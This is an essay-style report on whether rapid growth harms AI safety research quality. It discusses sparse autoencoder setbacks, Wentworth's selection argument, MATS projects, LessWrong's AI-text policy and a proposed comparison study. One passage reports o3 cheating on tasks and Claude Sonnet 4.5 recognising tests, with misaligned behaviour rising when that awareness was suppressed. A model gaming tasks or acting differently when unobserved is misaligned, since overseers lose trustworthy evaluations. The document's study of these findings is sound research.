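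The first negative result covered only one task, but others followed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on a range of similar detection tasks and concluded that simple methods could match them, even at spotting faulty data. They had been more hopeful a few months earlier, but wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that their results had become "substantially more negative". Their team overlaps with the one behind the first result, however, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both papers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which appeared at a leading conference in 2026, used artificial data for which the correct features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data.

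Defenders can point to some practical success. *AI in 2025* says a large company now uses sparse autoencoders to find personal information, and that public interpretability tools had begun to work some of the time. Some sceptics went further than Google DeepMind, including one researcher who argued on a forum that if simple methods keep doing better, interpretability as a whole may matter less than people thought.

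The case shows that many researchers in a field can take up a method that disappoints, but it's weak evidence against newcomers in particular. Google DeepMind's team said it had invested heavily in the method, and it had released a large set of ready-made autoencoders. Newcomers who used them were following the field's leaders, and a beginner with a few months and a small computing budget had good reason to start with free tools. The 44 outputs in the yearly review don't measure wasted effort, because studies that found fault with the method would count too.

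The correction came fairly quickly, from people who had worked on the method themselves. They picked a task that outsiders cared about and compared their tool with the simplest alternative. If every fellow had to include that comparison, researchers working on a crowded topic would waste less time, and a mentor could explain the requirement in one meeting.

### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

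John Wentworth made a more general criticism in *The Field of AI Alignment* in December 2024. He compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argued that they work on problems where they can make progress and give little attention to the problems that will decide whether humanity survives.

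The main cause he proposes is selection. He imagines two graduates who join a programme such as MATS or get a small grant. Alice tries to work out how to get an AI to reveal what it knows when its sensors can be fooled. After a few months, she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He gets modest results and feels he is making progress, so he continues and funders keep paying him, even if nobody has decided that his problem matters more than Alice's.

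To illustrate how strong this effect could be with invented numbers, suppose 50 newcomers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. Funders renew only those with results, who are 10% of the first group and 80% of the second. That leaves 5 people on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one, so the hard problem's share falls from 50% to 11%. After a second round with the same odds, it would be below 2%.

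Wentworth's mechanism doesn't depend on growth, since the percentages would be the same if 1,000 people had started. But growth could make it worse, because a funder with less time for each application has more reason to rely on a list of papers, which Bob has and Alice doesn't. The shortage of grantmakers and supervisors may therefore affect which problems people work on as well as how many people can work in the field.

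Wentworth adds that companies favour safety theories that let them keep building AI, and that individuals avoid problems with no obvious starting point. They then justify working on something easier by saying, for example, that their result will help with today's systems. He blames recruitment through student clubs, which he thinks attract fairly typical science students. In his experience, people with roughly the ability and training of a postdoctoral physicist do see ways to begin on such problems. He would recruit more of them and let them form a community mostly separate from the present field.

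He assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong problems and refers readers elsewhere for the evidence. He also concedes that, under his selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones. His argument explains how a field might go wrong without anyone noticing, but it doesn't establish that AI safety has.

One critical reviewer answered that much of what Wentworth condemns is sensible, because if two problems matter about equally, people should work on the one they can solve. The reviewer also said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and that most work in any field is poor but a few people do good work anyway. A more sympathetic reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but thought researchers could do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the whole problem. An organiser of ILIAD, the theory conference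 that Wentworth held up as a good example, was uncomfortable with the compliment and thought blanket dismissals of other research were silly.

The yearly review has evidence for both sides. It lists 91 outputs on attacking models and testing capabilities and only 10 on agent foundations, as Wentworth would expect, though the reviewers' bias towards publishable work exaggerates the gap. But not all newcomers join the most popular topics. According to *AI in 2025*, a large trend among newcomers was studying groups of interacting AI systems and people, and the reviewers had to add a category for it. The topics in that category have 62 outputs in total, more than sparse autoencoders, though some are by long-established researchers and an output can appear under more than one topic.

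Funders have since begun to pay for something like Wentworth's remedy. Jacob Tsimerman's institute is recruiting mathematicians, and the UK AI Security Institute has given grants to physicists and economists. If Wentworth is right about who can make progress on the hardest problems, these groups should produce ideas that other alignment researchers have not found.

### Shallow projects in a short programme

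In 2025 a MATS mentor made a narrower complaint after looking around the posters at the end of a recent cohort. A large majority of the projects looked "shallow" to him, and few seemed even to be heading towards deep scientific work. He said that he had only skimmed the posters and that three months is very little time. He made the remark during the dispute over fellows' ability, but unlike Oliver Habryka, he cared less about whether fellows worried about human extinction than about whether they wanted to understand how intelligence works.

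The mentor thought incentives were partly to blame. A mentor may want a fellow to spend three months thinking, but the fellow's next employer or funder will ask for a finished project. As an intern with Owain Evans in 2017, he had mostly thought about AI safety and had only a few blog posts to show for it, but he believed the time had helped him think more deeply later. For his latest cohort, he had chosen people who seemed happy to work that way. One unconventional applicant replied that almost every mentor she had looked at wanted somebody to test a specific hypothesis, which left her unsure whether to apply.

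The usual defence is that a short project is mainly training. A fellow who runs a modest experiment, finds an error in it and writes it up has learned something that will help with the next one, even if nobody cites the result. AI Safety Camp's organisers defended their programme this way. Ryan Kidd added that most of the technical mentors Habryka respected seemed to think people could learn to choose good questions on the job. On this view, a programme should be judged by what its fellows are doing three years later rather than by its poster session.

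That defence works only if people move on to harder problems. A fellow whose quick project leads to a job running more quick projects may never do so, and Wentworth's selection model predicts this outcome. MATS could check whether fellows move on by having experts compare each fellow's first project with their most recent one.

Another reply is that experiments on existing models have become more useful because the models now do things that safety researchers used to discuss only in theory. *AI in 2025* reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated on more than 2% of hard but normal tasks and on 44% of impossible ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested 58% of the time, against 22% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. When Anthropic suppressed that awareness by altering the model's internal activity, its rate of misaligned behaviour in scenarios built to tempt it rose from zero to between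 1% and 9%. Researchers had no such model to examine in 2020. The tools Anthropic needed came from the kind of experimental work that critics call shallow.

This is a good answer to the claim that such research is useless, but it doesn't fully address Wentworth's doubt that methods for today's models will work on systems far more capable than people. If he is right, experimental work could become steadily more useful in the short term without making progress on the hardest problem.

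### LessWrong and the rise in submissions

Much of the field's research and argument appears first on LessWrong, a forum that anyone can join. In 2023, its moderators reported in *LW team is adjusting moderation policy* that traffic had doubled in a year and that the quality of new submissions had worsened. The traffic figure came from Google Analytics, but the claim about quality was mostly one moderator's impression, based on noticing that he was voting down many more posts.

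The moderators began holding every comment from a new user until a moderator approved it. They also considered limiting newcomers to one comment a day and one post a week unless other users voted for their contributions. They held posts about AI to a higher standard than posts on other topics because there were so many of them. One moderator recommended that newcomers read several standard essays first and doubted whether it was always kind to encourage someone whose ideas showed little grasp of the problem.

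A filter like this can also reject good criticism from people who don't know the local vocabulary. The moderators themselves worried about groupthink, and partly for that reason they created a public page of rejected submissions with reasons, described in *[New] Rejected Content Section*. Anyone can read the page and judge whether the moderators have been too harsh, whereas no fellowship lets outsiders review its rejected applications.

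AI-written text then made the moderators' job harder. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* responded to a growing number of posts that seemed to be wholly or partly written by a language model. Established users could use AI if they checked and revised the result, and the forum later barred first-time writers from submitting any AI text. Weak posts by newcomers had once been fairly easy to recognise, but a language model can give a confused idea the structure and fluency of a real paper, so a moderator has to work through the argument to find out that it has no substance.

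In 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* changed the forum's rules again, requiring users to put text that an AI wrote or heavily revised in a labelled block. Automatic detection, which had applied to new users, now rejects unlabelled AI text from established users as well, and the moderators lowered the score that triggers a rejection. One moderator said he certainly didn't trust the "daily deluge of new users" to judge how much of their text was their own. He thought experienced users also misjudged this too often, though less often than new ones.

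Neel Nanda objected that he had written several widely read posts by dictating a draft, having a model tidy it and editing the result. He thought a label would lead readers to skip them. The moderators replied that all four posts he linked were fine and had scored zero on their detector. The rule seems to catch careless use better than skilled use, which is probably what the moderators want.

The forum doesn't seem to have published how many submissions it rejects, or how many of those are AI-written. One user searched the public page and found that moderators had rejected about 12 submissions by hand for AI writing in six months, while the automatic system had rejected the vast majority. The same user counted 507 accepted posts in February 2026. These figures cover every subject on the forum, and without a count of the automatic rejections, they can't show how fast poor submissions are growing.

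The user wanted the forum to judge posts by their content and welcome good alignment research even if an AI had written it. A moderator answered that current models couldn't do such research, at least not without an expert having to check it. Anthropic's automated researchers have since done some alignment research, but with the help of automatic tests, which most forum posts don't have.

### A comparison that could isolate growth

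None of this evidence separates the effect of growth from the effects of other changes. Models became more capable, AI tools made experiments and papers easier to produce, and mentors moved from theory to experiments. Any of these could have changed what newcomers published even if their number had stayed the same. LessWrong's moderators saw quality fall as traffic rose, but the visitors included many people who had only read about AI in a newspaper and had no plan to join the field. The fellows' publication rates have no comparison group, and Wentworth's mechanism would operate in a field of any size.

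A better study would compare programmes that grew quickly with programmes that stayed about the same size over the same years. Researchers would draw a random sample of projects from each programme, before and after the fast ones expanded, and include projects that never led to a paper. The estimate would be:

Effect of growth = change in quality at fast-growing programmes − change in quality at steady programmes

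Better models and tools affect both groups, so subtracting one change from the other should remove most of their influence.

Each meaning of quality needs its own measure. To test soundness, a team could rerun the main experiment and check whether the conclusion follows. To measure influence, it could count citations by people outside the programme, using only the first 18 months after publication so that older papers get no advantage. Usefulness is a matter of judgement, so a panel should include people who disagree, perhaps a theorist who shares Wentworth's view and an engineer from an AI company's safety team. They should read summaries that omit the researchers' names and programmes, and the study should report each panellist's scores separately, because an average would hide the disagreement that matters most.

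The study would need a large sample. If the share of sound projects fell from 80% to 70% at the fast-growing programmes and stayed at 80% at the others, distinguishing that fall from chance with reasonable confidence would take about 280 projects in each of the four groups, or roughly 1,100 in all. Detecting a fall of 20 points would take only about 70 per group. AI agents could now do much of the work of rerunning 1,100 experiments, with people checking a sample.

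Funders also expand programmes that seem to be doing well, so a fast-growing programme may have been improving already, and the study should check whether the two groups were following similar trends beforehand. MATS's third yearly cohort, which made room for more mentors, offers a cleaner comparison within one programme. Graders could score the projects without knowing who supervised them, to test whether the new mentors' projects are as good as the others.
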